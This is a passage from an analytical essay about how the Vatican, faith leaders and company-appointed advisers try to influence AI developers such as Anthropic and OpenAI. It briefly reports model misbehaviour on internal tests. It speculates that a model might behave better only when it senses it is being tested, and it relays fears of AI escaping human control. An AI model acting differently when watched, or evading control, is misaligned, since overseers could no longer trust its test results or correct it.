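In May 2026 Leo also set up a commission on AI to coordinate the work of the Vatican's departments. Its president is Cardinal Michael Czerny, who had helped present the encyclical. On 30 October the commission met about twenty researchers and other experts at the Vatican. The Pontifical Academy for Life organised the meeting jointly with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology. The participants included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who chairs the institute.

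Pope Leo gave scientists five considerations, quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. He said that the future of AI is "not pre-determined", that machines are "tools, not persons", and that people must never delegate certain decisions to them. He also said that the technology must serve the common good. Finally, he said that the ethical principles are mostly known already and that we now need "institutions capable of putting these principles into practice", above all international ones.

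He called this last point "perhaps the most urgent" and was more specific about it than about the others. AP's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race* reported that he wanted shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability, so that people could examine decisions about AI, challenge them when necessary, and obtain remedies for harm. Each of these last three requires more of a company than the one before. To let outsiders examine a decision, a company has to show them its evidence. If they can also challenge the decision, the company may have to delay a launch. Providing remedies means paying the people it has harmed.

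The Rome Call offered companies a set of principles and invited them to sign. By October 2026, the pope was saying that the world did not lack principles. His address implies that signing a list of them had not been enough, but he didn't say that the Call had failed, and the address can be read as the next step in the same project.

In the address, Leo also warned that people who see AI "merely as a race to be won" risk forgetting "those who are left behind". He preferred a reliable system to an extremely powerful one whose consequences are hard to foresee and control, according to Valledaostaglocal's *Mai delegare all'intelligenza artificiale la decisione di togliere una vita umana* (2026), and he said that society could redirect applications of AI or, when necessary, refuse them. If a pope persuaded rival labs or countries that they could live with each other's success, he would reduce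 the enmity that makes the race dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. He would have to persuade both sides, because a lab that becomes less hostile on its own may lose the race.

His preference for international institutions addresses the same problem. A national law can hold every company in one country to the same standard, but it does not bind their foreign rivals. The preference is consistent with subsidiarity, the principle that a task belongs at the lowest level that can do it well, because no single country can police a technology that companies develop in several.

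Nobody at the Vatican has yet specified which body would examine a decision by OpenAI or Google, who would appoint its members, or what would happen if the company or its government refused to cooperate. Five months after the encyclical appeared, Czerny told the meeting that the commission wanted to move from words and ideas to possible policies and concrete actions. "Who should do what?" he asked, according to Vatican News' *IA, llamamiento a favor de las normas y la responsabilidad humana*.

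### Supporters, enemies and a complaint about superintelligence

Anthropic welcomed the teaching more visibly than any other frontier developer, by sending Olah to the launch. Leo thanked him and accepted his invitation "to walk together, to listen and to speak" (Leo XIV, 2026, *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*). But Olah had objected beforehand to the passage denying that AI systems have experiences. Leo repeated that teaching in October, quoting paragraph 99 of the encyclical, which says that machines "do not feel joy or pain".

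Leo gave a practical reason for the teaching as well as a philosophical one. He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, as some people propose, could leave people who suffer harm to "confront a faceless entity". Letters from Leo connects the warning with Megan Garcia, whom the pope met in November 2025. Her 14-year-old son died in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot. According to the newsletter, the company behind the chatbot could escape blame if the law treated the chatbot as the responsible party. That would be a good reason to keep companies liable whatever AI systems are like inside, but it doesn't show that the systems feel nothing. A legislature could forbid cruelty to a machine and still make its manufacturer pay for harm it causes, much as the law protects dogs and holds their owners responsible for bites. So Anthropic could dispute Leo's view of machine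 experience and still accept everything he asks about accountability.

Several researchers at the October meeting were enthusiastic. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, called Leo "by far the clearest thinker on AI among prominent world leaders". Tegmark said strong moral leadership from the Vatican could help steer the technology onto a better path. Their support lends Leo technical credibility, but they were already critics of the industry.

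Some of the industry's investors were hostile. Letters from Leo, a partisan newsletter, reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen answered a papal message in November 2025 with a mocking meme, which he deleted after people in the technology world turned on him. In the message, Pope Leo had told a forum of Catholic technologists that innovation could be a way of taking part in God's creation, and asked them to build with moral discernment. If the newsletter's account is right, Andreessen either found even that mild request ridiculous or thought it useful to ridicule it. The deletion is a small success for reputational pressure, though he gave up nothing more than the meme.

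Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, went further. According to the same newsletter, he said in June 2026 that Leo was "working for the Chinese Communists", and in September he called him their "useful idiot". In closed lectures that Politico recorded, he suggested that Leo had seized on AI to distract from the Church's abuse scandals. With these accusations, Thiel doesn't rebut the pope's argument, because companies might still need independent oversight even if Leo's motives were as bad as he suggested.

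Thiel has other worries that deserve attention. He fears that restraint would let China win the race, which is the "someone worse would build it" argument applied to countries. An international agreement is meant to prevent that, but it works only if China joins and others can check what it does. He has also warned in his lectures that a global regulator would serve the Antichrist. Even for readers who don't share his theology, a global regulator poses a problem, because a body strong enough to restrain every AI developer would itself be very powerful, and Leo's objection to a few people deciding an AI's morality would apply to its officials too. In October, Leo described a more modest institution, where people could examine and challenge decisions and the injured could be compensated. But a more modest institution could do less about a company or government that ignored it.

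People who worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, complain instead that the encyclical says little about it. Russell expressed their fear in October, when he said that leading developers are trying to build superhuman machines and themselves admit that success would carry a high probability of killing everyone on Earth. The teaching that machines are tools fits awkwardly with that fear, because Russell is worried about machines that don't stay under their users' control.

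Leo has acknowledged the worry. TGCOM24 quotes him asking whether people will be able to control these machines in future or will become victims of their own inventions. OSV News' *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he warned against dismissing the risks to humanity, though he said he could still "sleep at night". "Tools, not persons" could be read as an instruction to build only machines that remain tools, which is close to Russell's advice to redirect development towards technologies that stay under human control. But a developer would need to know which systems the instruction rules out, and the five considerations don't specify them. Independent overseers might work that out later. If Russell is right about the danger, they would need to do so before anyone built such a system, because nobody would be left alive to benefit from a remedy.

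### Has the teaching changed a decision?

The pope's most specific request is that no one let an AI system decide to kill a human being. He also wants companies to submit to independent oversight and pay for the harm they cause. His appeals to use technology for the common good are too general to tell which companies have refused them.

Complying with the Church's requests would be harder for some developers than for others. A developer with no military customers loses nothing by promising never to build a killing machine, but the promise may be expensive for one that wants defence contracts. Denying legal personhood to AI requires no sacrifice from developers today. Oversight would be most burdensome if the overseers could delay a release.

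The encyclical can't have caused the limits on military use that led Anthropic to lose top classified work for the Pentagon, because the limits came first. Older Church teaching could have contributed, since Pope Francis had told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should choose to take a human life. But many secular campaigners and researchers had said the same, so Anthropic could have set the limits without the Church's influence.

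Oversight is a better candidate for the Church's influence, because the timing at least fits. Leo called for independent oversight in May, and on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic was prepared to admit outside evaluators voluntarily by the time of its share sale. But safety researchers had also asked for outside evaluation, and it may reassure customers and regulators, so the company had other reasons to offer it. The offer also falls short of what Leo wants. Invited evaluators can examine a company's decisions, but without a law behind them they may be unable to overturn those decisions, and the company can stop inviting them.

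Neither AP's nor Catholic Culture's report on the October meeting mentions a promise by any company. The only change reporters have traced is one Anthropic prompted in the wording of the encyclical. The teaching may still have affected developers, since an executive may have dropped a project after reading it and told no one. But a company that wanted credit for listening could easily name the decision, say what it had planned to do before, and estimate what the change cost. Until one does, the case that the encyclical constrains developers rests on the laws and institutions it may help create. Those would take years, and the most urgent of the institutions has no design yet.

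## Faith leaders consulted on how chatbots should behave

While the Vatican was preparing its encyclical, Anthropic was asking religious thinkers about the narrower question of how to give Claude a good character. Unlike a pope writing to the whole world, these advisers met the people who train the model. But Anthropic decided whom to invite and what to do with the advice.

The contacts began with Olah, who in the late summer of 2025 was looking for a Catholic theologian who would discuss AI consciousness without dismissing it, The Indian Express reported. Through the philosopher Peter Singer, he arranged an introduction to Charles Camosy, a bioethicist at the Catholic University of America. By January 2026 Anthropic was holding conversations with a larger group. Some lasted days, and some included the programmers who build the models. In *The Vatican and AI Brand Anthropic Are Working Together*,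 Jenkins attributes this account of the conversations to Brian Green, a Catholic who teaches technology ethics at Santa Clara University and took part in them.

### The meetings in San Francisco

On 30 and 31 March 2026, about fifteen Christian theologians, philosophers, clergy and business people spent an afternoon and a full day with at least four Anthropic employees in a boardroom at the company's headquarters. One guest, Greg Cootsona, is a Presbyterian minister who directs AI and Faith, which advises technology companies on ethics. He described the meeting in AI and Faith's *Near the Room Where it Happens*. The guests agreed to the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who was there. Cootsona was invited by email, and another guest, Green, was invited through a friend of a friend after Anthropic had asked for names, according to Scientific American's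 *The pope is warning about AI*.

Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, recalled in Business Standard's *To make artificial intelligence morally good, tech cos turn to religion* that staff first explained the models in layman's terms and the guests then responded. According to The Washington Post's *Can a chatbot have a soul?* (2026), the guests spent most of their time with the team that studies how the models work internally, and the discussions covered how Claude should treat people who are grieving or might harm themselves, what attitude it should take to its own shutdown, and whether it could be called a "child of God". Cootsona also heard about replies in which Claude had called itself broken and apologised for its "complete and utter failure". The staff, visibly pained, said that abuse from users could lead to such replies.

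In late April Anthropic invited a wider group, which included Jews, Hindus, Sikhs, Mormons and Greek Orthodox Christians. Jenna Nicholas, a Bahá'í venture capitalist, attended a two-day gathering that month and wrote about it in Religion News Service's *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering*. One of the main questions there was how to train a model to reduce loneliness instead of adding to it.

Anthropic published its own account, *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026), on 19 May. By then it had talked with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which it did not list. It called the subject "moral formation", meaning how a person, or by analogy a model, acquires a character that holds up under pressure. Anthropic hoped the conversations "might inform" its work on Claude. That wording accurately reflects how early the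 project was, but it does not commit the company to anything.

The New York Times reporter whose investigation The Indian Express carried interviewed Olah and 20 religious and philosophical thinkers. She concluded that Anthropic held the meetings both to learn how to apply moral wisdom to its models and to raise the possibility that the models are conscious. Many guests arrived sceptical about AI consciousness but left willing to take it seriously, and a few left convinced. Green, however, told The Washington Post that sentience was not central to the March meeting. The emphasis may have varied between meetings. Anthropic naturally did some of the teaching, because it knows things about its models that a rabbi or a monk doesn't. But advisers who learn about the technology mostly from the company will find it hard to contradict the company about it.

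### The Faith-AI Covenant

Anthropic and OpenAI sent representatives to a roundtable in New York around the end of April, the first event of a project called the Faith-AI Covenant. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva body that works with religious leaders on problems such as extremism and human trafficking, organised the event. It partnered with Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who went into British politics and now runs the company Precognition. Hindu, Sikh, Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist, Bahá'í and several Christian organisations took part, according to IBTimes UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable*.

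In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*, Shields said she wants the project to end in a "set of norms or principles" that companies will abide by. The first meeting doesn't seem to have produced any text. An admiring IBTimes UK report described it as a working session, not an occasion for announcements. The organisers planned further roundtables in Beijing, Bengaluru, Nairobi, Paris and Singapore, and a final summit in Abu Dhabi.

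A covenant that OpenAI, Sikhs and Greek Orthodox bishops could all sign would probably be at least as broad as the Rome Call. Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis, who was at the roundtable, pointed out that religious communities have different priorities. Shields argues for involving faith leaders because "Regulation can't keep up with this." She is right that legislatures are slow, but even a quickly drafted covenant can't make a company do something it doesn't want to do if there are no penalties.

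### How advice could reach Claude

In its May account, Anthropic said the conversations could affect Claude through the text of the constitution, the values it trains Claude to hold, and the behaviours it chooses to test. The constitution is about 29,000 words long. Amanda Askell, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI companies, drafted it with other employees after consulting outside experts.

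Suppose a priest convinces Anthropic that Claude should never hurry a mourner. Askell and her colleagues could add a passage about grief to the constitution. According to Scientific American, Claude's training includes criticising and revising its own answers using the constitution's principles. Claude might draft a brisk reply to a widow, compare it with the new passage and write a more patient one, and training would make patient replies more likely. Anthropic could then write test conversations with mourners to check whether the finished model follows the passage.

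The priest's advice could fail at any of these points. The drafters might reject it or soften it until it means little. Claude might learn in training to sound patient while still steering the widow towards a cheerful ending. Nobody will notice the problem unless someone writes the test conversations.

At least one adviser, the Silicon Valley priest and former technology executive Brendan McGuire, contributed to revisions of the constitution before the March meeting, according to Bryan (2026) in *Anthropic asks Catholic voices to weigh in*. Bryan does not say which passages McGuire changed. Anyone can compare the constitution's public versions, but only Anthropic and its advisers know who suggested each change and which of the advisers' proposals were not adopted.

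None of the participants has described having a vote, a veto or a right to an answer. Green told Scientific American that everyone in his meeting was keen to listen, but that there was also "a question of what do we do with this information". Cootsona came away thinking that there is "no single room" where anyone makes the decisions about AI. Their uncertainty carries more weight because both men liked what they saw. Leo's objection in paragraph 107 of the encyclical, that a few people would still be deciding the machine's morality, largely applies here.

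As Green understands it, Anthropic is "looking for what works" and will try a religious idea if it might improve the model's behaviour. This is a sensible way to treat an untested suggestion, but it means that the company judges the advice by its own measurements. A theologian can get a trial for a technique meant to make Claude more honest, but has no experiment to offer if the objection is that Anthropic is measuring the wrong thing or that Claude should not do a certain job at all.

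### An experiment with reminders

One trial that Anthropic has described began with a session with scholars who study neuroscience and character formation. Participants kept returning to how other people shape moral development. A mentor can act as an outside conscience, someone to turn to when a situation pushes you to act against your values. The researchers wondered whether something similar would help a model.

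The researchers gave Claude a tool it could call in the middle of a task to get a brief reminder of its own ethical commitments. Claude tended to call it just before an action with serious consequences, and often said that it had a conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into the process by which Claude decides what to do next, Claude misbehaved at "markedly lower" rates on several of the company's internal tests. Anthropic gave no percentages and did not name the tests, so outsiders cannot tell how common the misbehavior was or how much it fell.

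Anthropic also acknowledged that it didn't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from stopping to think, and said it would share more results soon. Researchers could separate the two by giving some copies of Claude a tool that interrupts them in the same way but returns something irrelevant, such as the date. If those copies behaved just as well, the pause would explain the result. The researchers could also insert the reminder without a pause. Even then, a third explanation would remain. A model may treat a sudden mention of ethics as a sign that it is being tested, and might behave better for that reason alone. The benefit could then disappear in ordinary use.

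The tool is a thin substitute for a mentor. A mentor knows things you don't and can tell you that you are wrong, while the tool repeats what Claude has already learned. It couldn't stop Claude either. (Psychologists have tried moral reminders on people, too.)

The experiment is nevertheless the clearest known case of these conversations leading Anthropic to do something. Anthropic's researchers came up with the tool themselves, but by the company's account the idea grew out of the session, and they might never have built it otherwise. But the tool took only some researchers' time and adds only a little to the model's work, and in return the company may get a model that customers can trust with more. Anthropic would have good commercial reasons to adopt it even if nobody there cared about virtue.

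### Conflicting advice and the "weighted average"

At the March meeting, Cootsona heard about an earlier discussion of what Claude should say to someone in despair. A Catholic had suggested reminding the person that they are a child of God and that repentance offers a way back. A Buddhist thinker had replied that the problem is attachment, and that we have no soul. Someone proposed training Claude to integrate the two views, and Cootsona wondered how anyone could do that.

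Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". The remark was offhand, and he might put it differently in writing. Taken literally, it is hard to apply. Nobody believes the average of "you have a soul" and "you have no soul", and it would not comfort a person in despair. Someone also has to choose the weights. Weighting by number of believers would give Christians more than a hundred times the influence of Jews, while weighting by the amount of text in the training data would favour religions with large written literatures over those based mainly on practice.

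Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, raises a related objection. People often think of religion as a rule book, he told the Associated Press in the report carried by Business Standard, and that picture fits Judaism, Christianity and Islam better than it fits many other traditions. A company that tries to extract moral principles from every religion will therefore favour some and distort others, particularly those whose followers don't see them mainly as systems of ethics. Paolo Carozza, a law professor at Notre Dame, worries about how models mix traditions. A living tradition can absorb outside ideas gradually and on its own terms, but AI, he said, often "throws it all together".

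Anthropic can answer part of this. It says it doesn't want to align Claude with any one tradition's worldview and is looking for accumulated thinking about how good character forms. A Catholic and a Buddhist might agree on much of this, such as the value of practice, examples and honest friends, while still disagreeing about the soul. Green also reports that the company has given up on writing a rule for every case and hopes to give Claude a good disposition, so Keane's complaint about rule books seems to apply more to Altman's remark than to Anthropic's project.

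Keane's criticism partly applies to Anthropic. Keane argues, in part, that taking the ethics out of a religion loses the doctrine, ritual and relationships. In the reminder experiment, Anthropic began with a relationship between two people and ended with a short text. The text seems to have helped Claude on the company's tests, so a crude borrowing can still be useful to a model. But that gives the people whose tradition it came from no reason to think the company has understood them.

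Disagreement among the advisers also gives the company more freedom. If fifteen traditions give several different answers about how to speak of death, Anthropic can find a respectable authority for most of the choices it might make. Advisers have more influence when they agree. Nicholas heard Bahá'í, Confucian, Christian and Sikh participants all say that people need each other and suffer when isolated. A company that had heard this and then built a chatbot to keep lonely people talking to it would find it harder to claim that the moral question was open.

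### Whether the interest was sincere

Some of the Christian guests in March wondered at first whether Anthropic was looking for political allies. It was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, and allies of President Trump had been attacking it. All four participants who spoke to The Washington Post came to believe the company really wanted outside views. Sullivan said that a year earlier she would not have called Anthropic a company that cared about religious ethics. She later compared its culture to that of a good college campus and thought it had engaged with religion more rigorously than other technology companies she had talked to. "It's not ethics washing," Green told Scientific American. He argued that religious thinkers would soon notice a pretence and the company would struggle to recover from the backlash.

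This testimony deserves weight because it is first-hand and some of it comes from people who arrived suspicious. But Anthropic chose the guests, and some of them would like to be invited back. Cootsona wrote that he hoped the conversation would continue and bring him closer to where decisions are made. Nondisclosure agreements also skew the testimony, because a participant who signed one can tell a reporter that the staff seemed sincere but may be unable to explain a doubt that rests on unpublished research.

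Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at the University of Oxford, thinks people should examine what companies do and what their business model pushes them to do, rather than whether they are sincere. Olah made a similar point when he told the Vatican that the labs' incentives would influence them "no matter how sincerely" they meant to do right. Green's testimony and Véliz's objection are therefore compatible.

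Sincerity still matters because people who mean what they say are more likely to act on it when doing so requires a moderate sacrifice. An anonymous participant told The Washington Post that talking about the implications of their work visibly affected senior staff. Employees who feel that way may object to a later decision.

Véliz also worries about the religious tone. She said that religious feeling can encourage a tribal loyalty that is hard to change by argument, and that it can give leaders more power to inspire obedience. On this view, calling Claude a child of God could make employees less willing to question the company, even if everyone who uses the phrase is sincere.

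Other critics ask who benefits from the association. Arab 48 reported objections to the Vatican launch from Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. Furlong argued that building tools to replace workers contradicts the pope's defence of the dignity of work. Gebru thought the Vatican should have supported people the industry has harmed, including workers and those who live near data centres. Her point also applies to San Francisco. The published accounts mention theologians, clergy, philosophers and investors among the guests, but no laid-off clerks or people living near data centres. A priest may know such people well and speak up for them, but he can't withdraw their labour or refuse planning permission for a data centre.

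One reply is that critics can attend and keep criticising. Furlong's own organisation took part in the New York roundtable. Brian Boyd, who works with religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, saw both public relations and "an earnest questioning" in the companies' interest. Rumman Chowdhury, a US science envoy for AI under President Biden, called the effort a distraction at best. It is hard to show that a meeting with clergy has distracted anyone from a particular law or investigation. But such meetings can easily leave out the question of whether to build a system at all. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, said that discussions of how to make a system good take it for granted that the companies will build it.

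### Release dates, customers and prices

None of the participants' published accounts mentions a discussion of when Anthropic should release a model, what it should charge or which customers it should turn away. Cootsona took several pages of notes and was free to report the topics, but he mentions only "some of the economic and broader ethical implications" of the work. Such questions may have come up elsewhere and gone unreported, since the nondisclosure agreements could cover plans for an unreleased model. Anthropic said in May that many later conversations would turn to work, institutions and the distribution of power. These topics are closer to its business decisions than Claude's character is.

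Sullivan recalled one question about who should have the product at all: whether third graders should be able to use a chatbot to learn to read. A firm "no" could cost a developer sales to schools. She gave the question as an example of the discussion's range and did not say that anyone reached a conclusion.

Following the advice about loneliness could also cost Anthropic money. If it trained Claude to encourage lonely people to ring a friend, and they then used Claude less, the company would lose some subscriptions and perhaps some of the business customers that private users bring in. If it measured that loss and kept the training anyway, the advisers would have constrained it. Anthropic could show this by publishing what the advisers recommended, what it changed and how people's use of Claude changed afterwards.

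## Ethics advisers appointed by the companies

Anthropic's religious guests talked mostly about Claude's character. OpenAI's expert advisers objected to sexually explicit conversation in ChatGPT, and the company has not launched it. Lawsuits, investors and engineering problems were also pushing OpenAI in that direction, so this may not be the kind of success that critics hope for.

### OpenAI's expert council

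OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. Most members study how technology affects mental health or child development. They include David Bickham, who researches young people's use of social media at Boston Children's Hospital, and Munmun De Choudhury, who uses computing to study mental health at Georgia Tech. The council had no specialist in suicide prevention, as the Ars Technica article *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* reported, although the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself had sued OpenAI that August.

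OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the council's job as advising, asking questions and helping define what healthy interactions with AI look like. "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," the company wrote, so the council has no veto. OpenAI promised to share what came out of the work, but did not commit to publishing the council's advice or responding to it.

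OpenAI had already consulted several of the experts informally. They helped it decide which parental controls to build first and how to word the alerts that parents receive when a teenager seems to be in distress. This advice was useful, and the company gave up very little by following it.

### The plan for an adult mode

Hours after OpenAI announced the council, Sam Altman surprised his staff with a post on X, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. He wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would soon allow more, "like erotica for verified adults", Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*. The council had met once by then, to get to know the teams it would advise. None of the press accounts mentions OpenAI asking the council about erotica before the post.

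*OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated by Hindustan Times, describes how OpenAI had earlier rejected sexual content. In 2021 its executives found that AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on the company's models, sometimes led users into violent sexual themes they had not asked for. OpenAI removed the game from its platform and banned erotica later that year. In 2024 some employees and executives suggested a range of products related to pornography, but others objected, partly because they feared for users' mental health, and the idea did not go ahead. The report also describes the company's case for changing its mind. OpenAI officials were uncomfortable forbidding sexual content to adults, and some staff thought the ban followed the same logic as old bans on LGBT material. Altman had also suggested that explicit content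 would probably bring in users and money.

In January 2026 OpenAI told the council that it was going ahead despite members' earlier reservations. The members were furious and unanimous, according to people who spoke to the Journal. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways into the sexual chats. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". (The Decoder describes a unanimous vote, but the members may simply have all said the same thing.)

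OpenAI continued with its plans for adult mode, which it had first scheduled for December 2025 and then for the first quarter of 2026. Early in March it postponed the launch again, saying that other products came first but that it still intended to release the feature eventually. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the feature would produce "smut rather than pornography", in text only, and that the company had a plan to monitor its long-term effects. On 26 March OpenAI confirmed that it had put adult mode on hold indefinitely. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) found in early September that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content and that OpenAI had set no launch date.

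### Why OpenAI put it on hold

OpenAI's stated reason for shelving its erotic chatbot is the best evidence that the council mattered. The company told the Financial Times that it wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments before it made a decision, according to the AFP report *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). The council had warned about emotional dependence in January. Earlier in March, OpenAI still planned to launch the feature first and study the effects afterwards.

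But OpenAI could have come up with this reason without the council. Its staff had listed emotional overreliance among the risks in internal documents that the Journal saw. Some employees also doubted that an erotic chatbot fit the company's mission of benefiting humanity.

The age checks were not working well enough either. OpenAI planned to keep minors out by predicting users' ages from their behaviour, but at one point the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. At that rate, it would let through about 12 million of the roughly 100 million under-18s who use ChatGPT each week. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports an error rate of roughly 10% for users in general, which may be a different measurement. The council had raised the danger to minors, but OpenAI's engineers could see it in their own test results.

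A second problem was that the engineers had trained the models to avoid sexual content, and reversing this reliably was harder than they expected. When they used training data that included sexual material, the models also described illegal acts, and the engineers struggled to filter out those descriptions.

OpenAI also faced legal trouble. The Next Web counted at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and OpenAI listed them among the main risks to its business in a financial document that investors saw the same week. The US Federal Trade Commission was asking several companies how their chatbots might harm children. The lawsuits that eight state attorneys general brought in October 2026, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) describes, came too late to explain the March decision.

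Some investors also asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", and The Next Web thought this might have been the decisive objection. According to Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, OpenAI was also dropping what it called "side quests" to concentrate on business customers. It closed its video app Sora in the same week. Sriram reported for Reuters that OpenAI shelved the chatbot to focus on core products. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* mentions the council's opposition, but none of the reports shows that the council's advice caused the decision.

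The timing also suggests that the council was not the main reason OpenAI stopped. OpenAI carried on for about two months after hearing the council's unanimous advice in January, and it stopped in the same week that it was cutting other projects.

The council may still have contributed. As with the two racing labs, an appeal to conscience can succeed once the prize shrinks. If OpenAI's executives came to agree with investors that adult mode would earn little, the council's existing objection could have been enough to affect the decision. In that case, both the advisers and the investors would deserve credit.

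The council could also have influenced OpenAI through the press. Someone told the Journal about the January meeting, and its report appeared shortly before OpenAI shelved the feature. Once the report was out, news coverage of any harm to a user of adult mode would have mentioned that the company's own advisers had predicted it. This gave investors who cared about OpenAI's reputation another reason to object, although nobody has reported that the leak prompted them to raise their concerns.

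OpenAI shelved adult mode, while xAI offers a sexualised avatar and Meta lets its chatbot engage in romantic role play. The press accounts mention no law that forbade OpenAI to do the same for adults. But OpenAI appears to have given up little, since its investors thought the product would earn little and its engineers couldn't yet make it safe. According to the reporting, the council opposed adult mode before OpenAI shelved it, but the reporting doesn't establish that the council's opposition caused the decision.

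### Google's council and Axon's board

Google's external council ended before anyone could learn whether the company would follow its advice. On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight members were to meet four times that year to discuss hard cases such as face recognition. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against her appointment because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April Google dissolved the council, saying that it couldn't function as the company had wanted.

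Employees had forced Google to change course within ten days, but the dispute was over who should advise the company. Google had presumably chosen James to represent conservatives, and her defenders could fairly say that a council on technology used by everyone should include some. Her opponents could reply that people whom the technology might harm had a stronger claim to a seat.

An ethics board had more influence at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras and does not train frontier AI models. Axon set up the board in 2018 and chose its members. In June 2019 the board published a report concluding that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. Axon agreed not to sell the feature for the time being. Rick Smith, the chief executive, cited both ethical concerns and technical limitations, so Axon, like OpenAI later, had an engineering reason to follow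 its advisers' recommendation. It also had no existing face recognition product to withdraw.

The board had less success with armed drones. In 2022 it voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools, despite pleas from board members. Nine members, a majority of the board, resigned, including Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI companies. Axon paused the project as the resignations became public. Many people outside the board had condemned the plan by then, so the resignations were probably not the only cause, but they had more effect than the board's vote.

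Axon has since returned to face recognition. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Officers did not see the matches while on patrol, and Axon called the trial early field research, not a product launch. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the ethics board, told the Associated Press he was concerned that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate and testing.

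Axon had therefore kept face recognition off its cameras for about six and a half years, more than half of them after most of the board had left. The law explains part of this, because California banned face recognition on police body cameras from 2020 to 2022. The ban came after Axon's decision, so it could have helped to sustain that decision but could not have caused it. Axon had promised only to wait. Better technology weakens the objection that face recognition is unreliable, but not the objection that the police should not scan the faces of everyone they pass, however accurately.

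### How to give advisers more influence

All three companies chose their own advisers. Such advisers can still oppose the company, as OpenAI's council did unanimously, and the company can't easily dismiss them as hostile when it selected them for their expertise. People may suspect them of being too compliant, but the greater danger is that the company will choose more agreeable people next time. An outside body, such as a medical association, could reduce this risk by appointing some of the members for fixed terms.

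Advisers are also harder to ignore when they publish their advice. Anyone can compare the Edmonton trial with what Axon's board wrote in 2019. OpenAI's council advised in private, and the public mostly heard one lurid phrase from an unnamed member. Outsiders still don't know whether the psychologists opposed adult mode altogether or would have accepted it with better age checks, so they can't tell what OpenAI would have to fix before trying again. If advisers published everything, companies would show them less unfinished work, but they could publish their conclusions and reasons and leave out trade secrets.

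Advisers also need to hear about a plan before the public does. Once Altman had promised erotica, he could not follow the council's advice without publicly backing down. Axon's board gave its successful advice before the company had promised a product. Early announcements do help critics outside the company, who can't object to a plan they haven't heard of. If OpenAI had said nothing in October and launched adult mode in December, investors and journalists would have had less time to resist it.

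Members who resign in public can put pressure on the company, but only once, and they give up their access to its plans. They also have to be free to explain themselves. By June 2026 OpenAI's list of council members no longer included Andrew Przybylski, an original member and a professor who studies human behaviour and technology. OpenAI gave no reason on the page, and his departure may have had nothing to do with adult mode. A silent departure puts no pressure on a company, whatever the reason. Employees who object take a larger risk, because they could also lose their salaries. OpenAI fired a vice president who had opposed adult mode, though it says it did so over an unrelated allegation, which she denies.

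None of the three bodies had a veto. Companies have a respectable reason to withhold one, since advisers don't answer to courts or shareholders if the decision turns out badly. But companies can grant lesser powers. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts, but its policy recommendations are not binding. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a model's release, though its members are directors of the company. A company could also promise to answer its advisers in writing before launching anything they have opposed.

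A veto can also be narrow. OpenAI could have let its council block adult mode until outside testers confirmed that the age checks let through no more than an agreed share of minors. The company would have known the standard in advance, and the council could not have kept raising it. The objection about emotional dependence would be harder to handle this way, because psychologists would first have to agree on how much is too much, and measuring it could take years.

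## Military use: Google's pledge and Anthropic's refusal

Google could not easily replace its engineers, which gave them leverage that none of these advisers had. In 2018 they used it to make Google give up a military contract and promise not to build AI for weapons. Google dropped the promise less than seven years later. In 2026 the US government put much heavier pressure on Anthropic, but Anthropic kept two limits on military use.

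### Project Maven and the promise

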